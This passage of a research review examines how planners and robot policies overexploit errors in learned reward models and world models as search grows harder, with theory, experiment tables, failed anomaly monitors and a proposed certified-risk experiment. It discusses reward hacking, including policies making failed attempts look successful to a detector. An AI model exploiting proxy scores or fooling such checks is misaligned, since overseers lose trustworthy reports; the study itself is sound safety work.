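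If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, w is 256 for that plan and 0 for the other 255. Then s² = (255² + 255)/256 = 255, so s is about 16. An error spread of 0.1 could therefore cancel a predicted gain of 1.6.

The proof holds whatever the source of the errors, so it also covers errors in a world model's predictions. Applied to risk instead of return, it shows that the chosen plan's excess risk is at most the average excess risk of all the candidates plus σₑ · s. Suppose that one of 256 hospital plans crosses the wet floor and has an excess risk of 49 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, while the others have no excess risk. The average is 0.19 and the standard deviation σₑ is 3.06, so the limit is 0.19 + 3.06 × 15.97 = 49 per 1,000. The planner reaches this limit if it picks the plan that crosses the wet floor.

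The lemma also shows how good a scorer must be before a search is certain to help. If predicted returns follow a normal distribution, the predicted gain and the distance s depend only on how many of the 256 plans share the weight. A guaranteed gain requires σₑ · s to be smaller than the predicted gain. Bakshi and Bose show how to translate σₑ into the correlation between predicted and true returns across the plans:

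| Plans sharing the weight | Distance s | Predicted gain, in standard deviations | Correlation needed for a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best 26 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.98 |

As a planner samples more plans, the possible loss grows faster than the top predicted return. With N plans, the return grows roughly as √(2 log N) and the loss as √(N − 1). That loss is a worst case, in which the scorer overrates precisely the plan that the planner picks. Losses are usually smaller in practice, although a planner that looks for high scores does tend to find overrated plans.

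Their main theorem gives the safest way to search. If the error spread σ is at least as large as the spread of the predicted returns, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, so the planner should not search. If σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from the straight-line weights (r = 2) at the temperature where λ · s = σ. A planner can calculate λ · s from its own weights, but it needs an outside estimate of σ.

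### The curve, and the check that gave no warning

Within each task, the change in true return came close to one curve,

change in true return = a·d − b·d²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling has the same shape. The fits explained between 79% and 99% of the variation. For HalfCheetah and Hopper the return peaked near d = 1.2 and d = 1.0, while for the drawer and the plate, with 500 labels, it fell from the start. These are fits to existing data, so they are weaker evidence than the advance prediction in the 2022 study.

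Theory also predicts the initial slope. For small d, the true return changes by about √2 · ρ · σ_J · d, where σ_J is the spread of true returns among the planner's proposals and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true returns across them. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings. As the planner searches harder, the weighted average of its plans' true returns rises only while predicted and true returns are positively correlated under its current weights.

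Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor guide to how well the model scores a planner's proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns across the planner's own proposals. The Hopper scorer showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation with the true reward of only 0.08 for single steps of the labelled data but 0.66 across the proposals. The two tasks differ because a held-out pair consists of two recorded clips, while the planner compares 256 noisy versions of one short plan. An average error bound for a world model is a poor guide to its accuracy on the planner's proposals for the same reason.

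More labels helped with the drawer but not with the plate. With 2,000 artificial labels, hard search raised the drawer score from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate score from 977 to 319. The source of the labels mattered more. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 drawer comparisons, let the planner search against it, and used another 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data.

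### Where harder search helped

On another task, opening a window, harder search improved the result at every label budget. The score was 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search. Most of the states the arm visited lay outside the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliar states alone do not make a scorer exploitable. The proposed plans better explain why this task differed from the others. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selecting among the noisy plans raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, noise lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2, and selection recovered only part of the loss.

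In the test closest to the world-model question, Bakshi and Bose replaced the true dynamics with five small networks trained on logged transitions, and planned with the true reward. The result was also reassuring, because hard search still beat the cloned policy, scoring 688 against 412 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 against 898 on the drawer task. When a learned scorer replaced the true reward, harder search through the same networks lowered the HalfCheetah score from 377 to 255 and the drawer score from 842 to 650. In these tests, an imperfect reward did far more damage than imperfect dynamics.

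Scores with the learned dynamics were still lower than the 980 and 1,090 that hard search with the true reward had reached in the exact simulator. The comparison covers only two tasks at one search strength, so it cannot establish whether the shortfall grows with optimization pressure. A planner's average return can also rise while its risk of a rare accident increases.

### Calibrating the temperature

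The theorem requires an estimate of σ. One candidate is the disagreement among several scorers, but this underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels shared mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, have an independent judge rank each pair, and let c be the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way. If returns are normally distributed, the correlation between scorer and judge is

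ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½))

and σ is √(1 − ρ̂²) times the spread of the predicted returns. With 75% agreement, ρ̂ is 0.71 and σ is 71% of that spread. With 50% agreement or less, the planner does not search at all.

With a judge that ranked pairs by their true returns, the calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. Hard search with the same scorers had succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. But the calibrated planner earned only 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate, so on these tasks the rule mainly prevented harm. The rule helped on Hopper (539 against 502), fell short of the cloned policy on HalfCheetah, and lost some of the benefit on the window.

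Human judges were less dependable. When the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule allowed too much search, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. A judge who shares the scorer's mistakes will confirm them, just as a gold simulator can share a world model's errors. Both researchers also marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, so only the easy pairs counted. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10.

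The preprint's evidence is limited because all the tasks are simulated, the scorers are small networks, and the human labels come from two people. Most results average 10 runs, which combine five scorers with two starting states and so are not fully independent. The guarantee covers only the selection among plans at each step, not the effects of noise or of events beyond the 20-step horizon. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used an AI model, Claude, for the code, derivations and writing, and say they reviewed all of it.

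### Choosing a common axis

Temperature works as a horizontal axis only for MPPI, and the number of rounds only for CEM, so plotting several planners together requires a quantity they all share.

Planning horizon is one measure of how hard a planner searches. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor, which reduces the value of distant rewards. In small random environments with models learned from limited data, an intermediate horizon gave the best real results, and the best horizon grew as the models improved. A longer horizon lets more policies look optimal under some possible model, so the planner has more ways to fit the model's errors. They found the same pattern when they enlarged a network that learned to land a simulated spacecraft inside a learned model. The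 network's score in the model kept rising with size, but its real score fell beyond about 250 hidden units.

Horizon cannot rank planners by strength, because a weak planner and a strong one can both look 20 steps ahead. Changing the horizon also changes the problem. Errors build up more over a longer plan, but a longer plan can also reveal dangers that a shorter one misses, such as Hopper's falls. An experimenter should therefore fix the horizon within each curve and repeat the curve at a few horizons.

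Compute is easy to count for any planner. Honda gives the compute for one MPPI update as the number of samples times the horizon times the compute for one model step. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, MPPI simulated 256 × 20 = 5,120 steps per decision at every temperature, so a compute axis would put gentle and hard search at the same point. Their CEM planner failed in all 10 of its runs on the plate, and the collapse persisted when they gave it the same budget as MPPI. A compute axis shows how much search an operator has the resources to run, but searches that use equal compute can apply different amounts of pressure.

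Distance from the reference policy is a better measure of selection, but it also depends on the planner, which is why Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare optimizers. In the cornering example, CEM's distribution is 8.3 nats from its starting point after five rounds and 30.6 nats after thirty, although the mean speed rises by only 0.01 m/s. Nearly all the extra distance comes from the distribution getting narrower. Gradient search returns a single plan, whose KL divergence from any continuous distribution is infinite. The distance for best-of-256 search can be defended as either ln 256 = 5.5 nats, relative to the 256 plans already drawn, or 4.5 nats, relative to the policy that generates them.

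Distance is still useful for comparing planners that weight the same set of proposals. Bakshi and Bose found that exponential and straight-line weights gave similar true returns at equal distance. When they fitted their curve only to exponential weights, it predicted the returns under straight-line weights with an error of 16% to 57% of the spread in those returns.

The proxy score is the most useful common axis because every planner optimizes it. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. If two planners reach the same predicted score but different gold scores, the difference shows how much each exploits the model. Agrawal and colleagues saw such a difference in a maze task, where the gap between the model and the simulator grew during gradient search but stayed close to zero with CEM.

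The experimenter has to choose carefully which proxy score to plot. For the plate, and for the drawer with human labels, harder search lowered the scorer's own rating of the episode the robot carried out. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at the time but no longer looked good when it planned again. If episode ratings were plotted, the hardest searches would therefore appear to be the weakest. Plotting the score predicted for each plan when the planner chose it avoids this problem.

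For a certified planner, the horizontal axis should also show the quantity that the search improves, such as predicted delivery time, rather than the certified risk. In the hospital, the certified risk was 1 in 1,000 at every search length, so plotting it would have put all the points on one vertical line.

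## What happens when planners search longer in learned world models

Several research groups have let planners search for longer and longer in a learned world model, then executed the resulting plans in a simulator. These experiments come closest to the adapted design, but their models are neural networks with no validated limit on their errors, so none is certified. One study calls some of its plans "certified", meaning only that they satisfy the constraints inside the model. The results therefore show how planners behave in ordinary learned models, but don't test whether a certificate would hold.

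### A controller evolved inside a model of a game

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early example in *World Models* (2018). Their agent played a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. A neural network first learned the game's dynamics from recordings of random play. An evolutionary algorithm then improved a small controller using only the network's imitation of the game. The score in the imitation was the proxy for the gold score in the real game.

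The network had a temperature setting that controlled how much randomness went into each predicted step. (It is unrelated to MPPI's temperature.) The scores below are averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Temperature of the model | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
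| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the evolved controllers survived almost to the end in the model by moving in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing. In the real game, they did no better than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210.

More randomness made such tricks unreliable, so the controllers had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the real score was higher than the predicted score. At 1.30 the real score fell again, as usually happens when a model is too conservative.

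Ha and Schmidhuber varied the proxy rather than the optimization pressure, so their table is not an overoptimization curve. Picking the temperature of 1.15 for its score in the real game would also break the rule against using gold scores for selection.

### Plans that get worse with more rounds

Tian and colleagues varied the optimization pressure directly. The planners they studied receive a picture of the goal. An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and the world model predicts how the latent state changes after each block of five actions. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final state and the latent state of the goal picture. For the gold evaluation, the researchers ran the plan in a simulator, calculated the same distance using the final image it actually produced, and recorded whether the agent solved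 the task.

The clearest result is for a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door into another room. The test used CEM as the planner and the developers' public release of DINO-WM as the world model. On 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30. A 60-round search ended at 28%. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose, which is overoptimization in the same sense as in the 2022 language-model study.

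The same planner's success rate fell much less on two tasks with another released model, LeWM. It fell from 68% to 64% when a robot arm had to move a cube, and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, a second two-room task. These declines are eight and six problems out of 200. Chance alone would produce a small decline, because the last round is compared with the best round, which was chosen after the results were known.

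Tian and colleagues also propose a test of whether a planner needs repair. They run the planner once on each problem, execute its plan after every round, and count the problems that at least one of these plans solves. The adversarial rate is the share of those problems that the final plan fails to solve. They applied the test to thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without and with their proposed repair, the round-trip check.

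| World model, task and planner | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
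| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

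Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three models.

A planner can have a high adversarial rate without getting worse over time, for example if its plans succeed at random in each round. CEM solved 122 Wall problems in at least one round but never more than about 83 in any single round, so the set of problems it solved changed between rounds. Its success curve on Wall also falls, which shows that it did get worse there. For the other combinations, the success curve is better evidence of decline than the adversarial rate.

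The losses involve errors in the model's rankings. Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier, successful plan with the final, failing one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The model gave the failing plan the lower cost every time, so each is a reversed pair like those in the theory of exploitability.

### Why the model gives no warning

An operator might hope to catch bad plans by looking for oddities in the model's predictions. Tian and colleagues tested several such scores on problems that an earlier round had solved, comparing those where the current plan still worked with those where it now failed. They measured each score by the chance that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. This chance is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

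The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training image scored 0.47 and 0.46. Several more elaborate novelty scores did no better than 0.56 and 0.63. The planner chooses its actions to make the predicted final state look like the goal, which is an ordinary image, so the predicted final state looks ordinary whether or not the plan works.

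Checking the size of a plan's actions helps a little. On Wall, many bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and scores based on action size reached 0.61 to 0.63. Forbidding such actions cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. There, the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. In TwoRoom, the same limit lowered the adversarial rate to 1% but also reduced success from 77% to 70%.

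Another measurement on Wall shows how the search goes wrong. The researchers executed 50 of the planner's candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference in cost between two candidates appeared when they were executed. By round 20, only 44% did. The early rounds compare very different plans, and the model usually ranks them correctly. As the candidates become more alike, the real differences between them probably shrink faster than the model's errors do, and the planner increasingly selects plans whose costs the model underestimates. The human labels in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task had the same weakness.

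### Wrong labels and the round-trip check

Much of the damage on Wall comes from a mistake in the data. In the images that DINO-WM learned from, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in the agent's position, and the planner picks actions that are too large. The model's validation loss looked normal despite the mistake.

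Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and the final plan's success rose from 39% to 82%. Extra training on the original labels reached only 42% success on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction. This is the best causal evidence in any of these studies, because the experiment removed one known error without changing the planner. The result also makes the steepest decline less typical. But mislabelled Wall positions can't explain the losses on Cube or Reacher, which are different tasks with their own data.

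The round-trip check repairs the planner without correcting the model. A small second network learns from recorded data to look at two successive latent states and work out which actions led from one to the other. During planning, it reads the actions back from the predicted states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a block of five actions adds up to 8 units of movement, but the predicted states look like a movement of 4. The mismatch is 4, and the planner adds a penalty based on its square to the plan's cost:

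cost with check = predicted cost + λ · (average squared mismatch)

The planner then picks a working plan over a failing one if the failing plan's extra penalty is larger than the amount by which the model wrongly scores it higher. The planner only has to rank the two plans correctly, so it doesn't need to detect a bad plan without comparing it to another.

The network estimates only the sum of the five actions because many different sequences lead from one state to the other. In TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sums. A network that estimated the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

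The check raised success for all seven planners in the worse group, significantly for five of them, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Wall, the check reached 76% success, compared with 56% for stopping CEM at its best round and 61% for penalizing plans on which five versions of the model disagreed. All five versions probably shared the position error.

Two results are reasons not to use the check everywhere. It lowered success in five of the six combinations where there was little to repair, though some of those differences are small. On Wall, the success rate with the check fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60. Once a check is part of the cost function, the planner optimizes against it too, so the check may only delay the decline.

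Replanning hides many of these failures. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. CEM then solves 88% of the problems after its second plan, almost the same as with the check. A second attempt is reasonable when an agent has ended up in the wrong room, but it would come too late after a collision in a hospital passage. Safety tests should therefore also record the first plan's results.

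### Gradient search that stops helping

In *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), searching longer is more wasteful than harmful. The paper studies a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's world model, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper two select intermediate goals, and the lowest selects movements. The standard planner uses up to 90 steps of gradient search.

They stopped the search at several points in 720 situations, executed the plans from the same simulator state, and compared the predicted and actual distances to the current subgoal. (The distances are between latent states, so they have no physical unit.) The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, and was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling and ended at about 6.7, less than a third of the actual distance. Optimism, the gap between the two, rose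 from 8.6 to 16.7.

The actual error rose by only 0.6 after its lowest measured point, so this is closer to a plateau than to the decline on Wall. The rise in optimism is still a safety problem, because someone who certified a plan from its predicted result would misjudge the actual result by more after 90 steps than after 10, even though the robot ended up in much the same place.

The researchers then tested whether the model could still compare plans well. At 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. Optimized plans came from separate runs of the gradient search, recorded plans from training data that started in a similar state, and proposed plans from a network that had learned to suggest actions for a given goal.

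| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation of predicted and actual error | How often the model picks the best plan | Actual error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposed | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

In picking the best of eight plans, the model did no better than chance (12.5%) on the optimized plans, but about twice as well as chance on the recorded ones.

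To see why, write the predicted error of a plan as its actual error minus the model's optimism about it. Optimism that is equal for every plan does not affect the ranking. Suppose that three recorded plans have actual errors of 20, 25 and 30 and the optimism is 1, 2 and 1. The predictions are 19, 23 and 29, in the right order. If three optimized plans have actual errors of 23, 24 and 25 and the optimism is 15, 17 and 20, the predictions are 8, 7 and 5, and the worst plan looks best. (These numbers are invented.)

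Gradient search makes the second situation more likely. The direction that lowers the predicted error fastest is the sum of two directions, one that lowers the actual error and one that raises the optimism:

−∇(predicted error) = −∇(actual error) + ∇(optimism)

The second part continues as the first runs out. A model with small errors can still give misleading directions if the optimism changes steeply between neighbouring plans. The optimized plans may also be closer to each other in real quality, which would make them harder for any model to rank. The correlation of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the model's predictions have become useless across the whole maze.

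The recorded plans were the easiest to rank, with the highest rank correlation, but they led to the worst outcomes because they weren't made for the current goal.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose a planner that relies less on search. Its proposal network is trained on segments of recorded behaviour, each labelled with the state it actually led to. The network generates a set of plans, and the planner uses the unchanged world model to select the one with the lowest predicted cost. An optional second stage adjusts all the plans by a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original plan.

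In the maze, the old gradient planner succeeded in 67.6% of episodes, selection among suggestions in 78.7%, and selection after five gradient steps in 89.1%. The last method used about one twenty-sixth as much compute as the old planner. On one of the models, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. Success seems to peak and then decline slightly, but the drop from two steps to twenty is only six episodes out of 150.

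Stronger evidence comes from a different task, in which a simulated arm had to move a cube. With a two-level model, a single suggestion solved every episode without any search. Searching for just five gradient steps lowered the success rate to 92%.

The maze also provides some evidence of what the planner was exploiting. When the researchers translated the upper level's intermediate goals into maze coordinates, 2.34% of the goals in failed runs lay inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs of the same tasks. The new planner without gradient steps reduced the overall share from 2.31% to 0.31%.

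### A study without growing exploitation

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* is the main evidence on the other side and the only one of these studies to count safety violations. Its simulated robot drives around a small area collecting goals. In the easier task, it must stay out of eight hazard zones. The harder task has ten zones, plus ten vases it must not touch. An episode ends at the first violation. The world model learned from 2,022 logged trajectories for the easier task and 3,442 for the harder one.

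The model includes a safety network that predicts the robot's distance to the nearest hazard. Subtracting a safety margin from this distance gives the remaining clearance h, and each planned step has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ 0.95 · h(current state)

A robot with 1 m of clearance may lose at most 5 cm of it in one step. Successive convexification treats this limit as a hard constraint. It replaces the model near the current plan with a linear approximation, solves the simpler problem, and repeats from the new plan. The version that worked well starts from a plan found by MPPI. The comparison also included MPPI and CEM alone, and all the planners replanned after every step.

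The paper calls a plan certified when the method has converged and the plan meets the safety condition throughout the model. This is a proof about a plan in an unvalidated model, like the one for the hospital robot. The networks also have limits on how sharply their outputs can change, which bound the error of the linear approximation but not the distance between the model and the simulator.

#### Optimism about reward

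The study measured the optimism of each executed plan by comparing its predicted return with the return the robot then received. Each planner's average optimism was between 2.05 and 2.19 with a planning horizon of 10 steps, between 2.20 and 2.44 at 20 steps, and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. At the longest horizon, the average for the combined planner, MPPI followed by convexification, was within 0.05 of the sampling planners' averages and not clearly different from them. Longer planning may not be the cause of the differences between horizons, because each horizon had its own world model.

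The optimism was large compared with the roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points that MPPI and CEM collected in an average episode. Much of it probably came from the network that estimates rewards beyond the horizon, which the study deliberately trained towards the better outcomes in the data. Such a bias affects every planner in much the same way, so we would expect equal optimism if the planners added little exploitation of their own.

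These figures mainly compare kinds of planner. A fairer test of optimization pressure is to compare MPPI and CEM with themselves when each drew 128 times as many samples. In the easier task, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while its violation rate barely changed, from 23% to 24%. CEM's return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its violation rate rose from 18% to 26%. With 120 episodes at each setting, that 8-point rise is suggestive at best. In the harder task, both planners' returns rose with the extra samples, and their violation rates changed little.

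#### Violations at different safety margins

A larger margin made the robot safer in the easier task. The combined planner violated the limits in 57% of episodes with no margin and in 7% with a margin of 0.5 m, but its return fell from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. In the harder task, the violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m.

The reversal is probably due to crowding. With so many obstacles, the robot often had no nearby plan that kept half a metre from all of them, and it continued with a plan that broke the condition. Convexification converged on such a plan in 26% of steps with the half-metre margin and in none without a margin. A conservative certificate helps only if the system has a safe action to take when no plan passes. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trusted backup controller for such cases, but the study had none.

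This model usually gave a warning before a violation, unlike the models in Tian's tests. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that had failed the safety condition in the model. A violation followed within the planning horizon about once in 2,000 steps after a plan that passed, compared with once in 30 after one that failed.

The difference may come from the planners' objectives. In the image-based tasks, they minimized the same distance that the researchers then examined for warnings. Here they maximized reward, with safety as a constraint. This puts pressure on the safety prediction only when the constraint rules out plans with higher reward. That is still a concern, since the hospital robot's fastest route went through the hazard, but the search has fewer chances to find an error.

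Violations without a warning are the closest thing in this literature to excess risk, because those plans had passed the model's check. In 720 episodes per setting, MPPI had 5 such violations with the smaller number of samples and 7 with 128 times as many, while CEM had 6 and 13. Together, the two planners had 11 violations in 1,440 episodes with fewer samples and 20 in 1,440 with more, or roughly 8 and 14 per 1,000. The combined planner had 12 in 720, and the study found no statistically clear difference between it and any of the others.

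These counts are compatible with longer search having no effect, and also with it doubling the excess risk, which would matter a great deal to a hospital with a limit of 2 per 1,000. The paper's finding of similar optimism is sound for average reward, but the study was too small to rule out more exploitation in rare accidents. It also covered only two tasks, with two-dimensional actions and one trained model per setting.

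### Robot policies trained in imagination

Planning is one way to optimize against a world model. Another is to train a policy inside it, so that each training step moves the policy towards behaviour that scores highly in the model. The number of training steps then replaces the number of planning rounds as the measure of optimization.

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A video model generated what the camera would show after each group of actions, until the attempt was complete. A second network then classified the generated video as a success or a failure. Reinforcement learning made the more successful actions more likely, without a KL penalty.

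The researchers first let the original policy make 128 real attempts and trained the video model on all of them, including the failures. Without these attempts, the model would have seen mostly successful demonstrations and could not have simulated failure properly. In a separate physics simulator, average success over four tasks rose from 33.6% before training to 47.1%. With 1,280 initial attempts, it reached 57.6%. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece over a peg with 5 mm to spare, success rose from 53% (16 of 30 trials) to 70% (21 of 30).

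Training in imagination also did well in an independent comparison on real robots. *WorldSample* (2026) tested four methods on five tasks. WMPO averaged 69%, and VLAW, which alternates between improving the world model and improving the policy, averaged 64%. HIL-SERL, a method that learns on the real robot with human interventions, averaged 56%. The paper's own method, which adds generated experience to real trials, reached 82%.

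These policies gained more from their world models than they lost to the models' errors. But a final success rate is only one point on the curve of success over training. A policy that ends at 70% might have reached 75% halfway through training, or might still have been improving. To draw the curve, an experimenter would save the policy at regular intervals and measure its success both in the video model and on the robot. Calculating the optimism also requires both measurements, because it is the amount by which success in the video model exceeds success on the robot.

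Zhu and colleagues report that their success detector had an F1 score above 0.95, and they take this as protection against reward hacking. F1 combines the share of successes the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Like an average error bound, a high F1 score gives only partial protection once a policy has learned to make failed attempts look successful.

The usual remedies are meant to keep the model accurate in the states the policy is starting to visit. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a move from training in a fixed simulator to improving the policy and the simulator together. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) updates its world model in each round with the current policy's successes and failures. It also screens imagined attempts in two stages before using them. The first stage keeps attempts in which the task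 seems to progress, and the second checks that the motion in the video matches the actions, much like the round-trip check.

*DreamTrue* trains its model with extra examples of what happens when actions change. This cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and left almost no overall bias. The test used fixed policies, so it did not measure whether the improvement holds under optimization.

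### What separates the cases

The type of planner does not explain why some searches go wrong. CEM lost half of the problems it had solved on Wall with DINO-WM, but none on PushT or PointMaze with models from the same family. Agrawal and colleagues found that gradient search exploited a maze model more than CEM did, but the convexification study found no such difference.

A model can become much more accurate on held-out data without becoming any safer to search. Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

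A better explanation is that the decline occurs only when the search can reach an error that lowers the predicted cost. Correcting the positions on Wall removed such an error and nearly all of the decline. In the maze, drawing plans from a network trained on recorded behaviour kept the search away from the errors and reduced average optimism from 17.4 to 1.2.

The most common fix is therefore to keep plans close to the data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to earlier methods that kept imagined runs short or lowered the value of unfamiliar actions. In *Back on Track* (2026), Crosby, Wang and colleagues use a planner only when a robot seems to have stopped making progress. The planner searches around the robot's usual actions, in combinations common in recorded data, and soon hands back control. Average success on ten simulated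 tasks rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. Crosby and colleagues say that such search reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. The failing plans in Cube illustrate why, since they consisted almost entirely of ordinary actions.

Frequent replanning may also have protected the robot in the convexification study, because it executed only the first action of each plan before looking again. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Bakshi and Bose's planner also replanned at every step and still did worse with harder search when a learned network scored its plans.

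The most direct indicator is the share of the predicted difference between two candidates that is real. On Wall, this share fell from 85% to 44% between rounds 10 and 20, but with the round-trip check it was still 80% in round 20. In the maze, the model could no longer rank the optimized plans at all. An experimenter can estimate the share by executing a few dozen of the planner's candidates at several points in the search. If the share is falling, a longer search will increasingly select plans because of the model's errors, even if the success rate has not yet dropped.

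## The adapted experiment: design, controls and expected curves

No published study appears to combine a certified world model, a range of planner strengths and a separate gold evaluator, as the adapted design does. Tian and colleagues used a range of planner strengths and a gold simulator, but their world model was not certified. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* added a safety limit, but used an unvalidated model and only two sample sizes for each sampling planner.

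*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match for the certificate. Its certifier checks a fixed sequence of control inputs before a robot executes it. The certifier uses an imperfect model and a few single-step observations of the real system to build a tube around the predicted path. It approves the plan if the tube misses every unsafe region. The tube is guaranteed to contain the real path only if the user supplies a correct limit on how quickly the model's error can change between neighbouring states.

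In tests on a simulated point mass and a simulated vehicle, the certifier refused every plan that entered a region without data. A simpler method, which fits one error limit to all the observations, approved every such plan for the point mass, and half of its certificates were false. More data made this method worse on the vehicle. The share of real paths in unfamiliar regions that stayed inside its tube fell from 42% with 25 observations to 4.5% with 400, because the new observations came from a familiar corridor and only narrowed the tube.

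The plans in these tests were designed by hand or produced by a learned policy. Nobody searched for plans that the certifier would wrongly approve, so the results cannot show whether false certificates become more common as planners get stronger.

Two other papers cover smaller parts of this experiment. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) certifies a planner that uses a learned model, but the certificate is about missed reward, so a dangerous planner could still pass. The certificate holds if, after allowing for model error and limited data, no single fixed action is estimated to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. In *pico-WAM* (2026), two models choose from the same pool of 256 plans and a simulator scores their choices, but the paper tests only one search strength and has no certificate.

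A laboratory could fill the gap with a fairly cheap simulated experiment. The protocol below is a proposal, and its numerical settings are suggestions.

### A limit instead of a score

In the 2022 study, the optimizers tried to raise the proxy score. A certified planner gets two numbers from its world model and treats them differently:

maximize predicted return, subject to certified risk ≤ ε

ε is the permitted risk, such as 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. A harder search finds plans with higher predicted returns. Certified risk may rise at first if faster plans are also riskier, but it can't exceed ε. After that it stays flat however hard the planner searches, so gold risk is the curve to watch.

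The main outcome should be excess risk, which is gold risk minus certified risk. If the planner takes more of the risk that the limit allows and the model predicts it correctly, both risks rise together and excess risk stays at zero.

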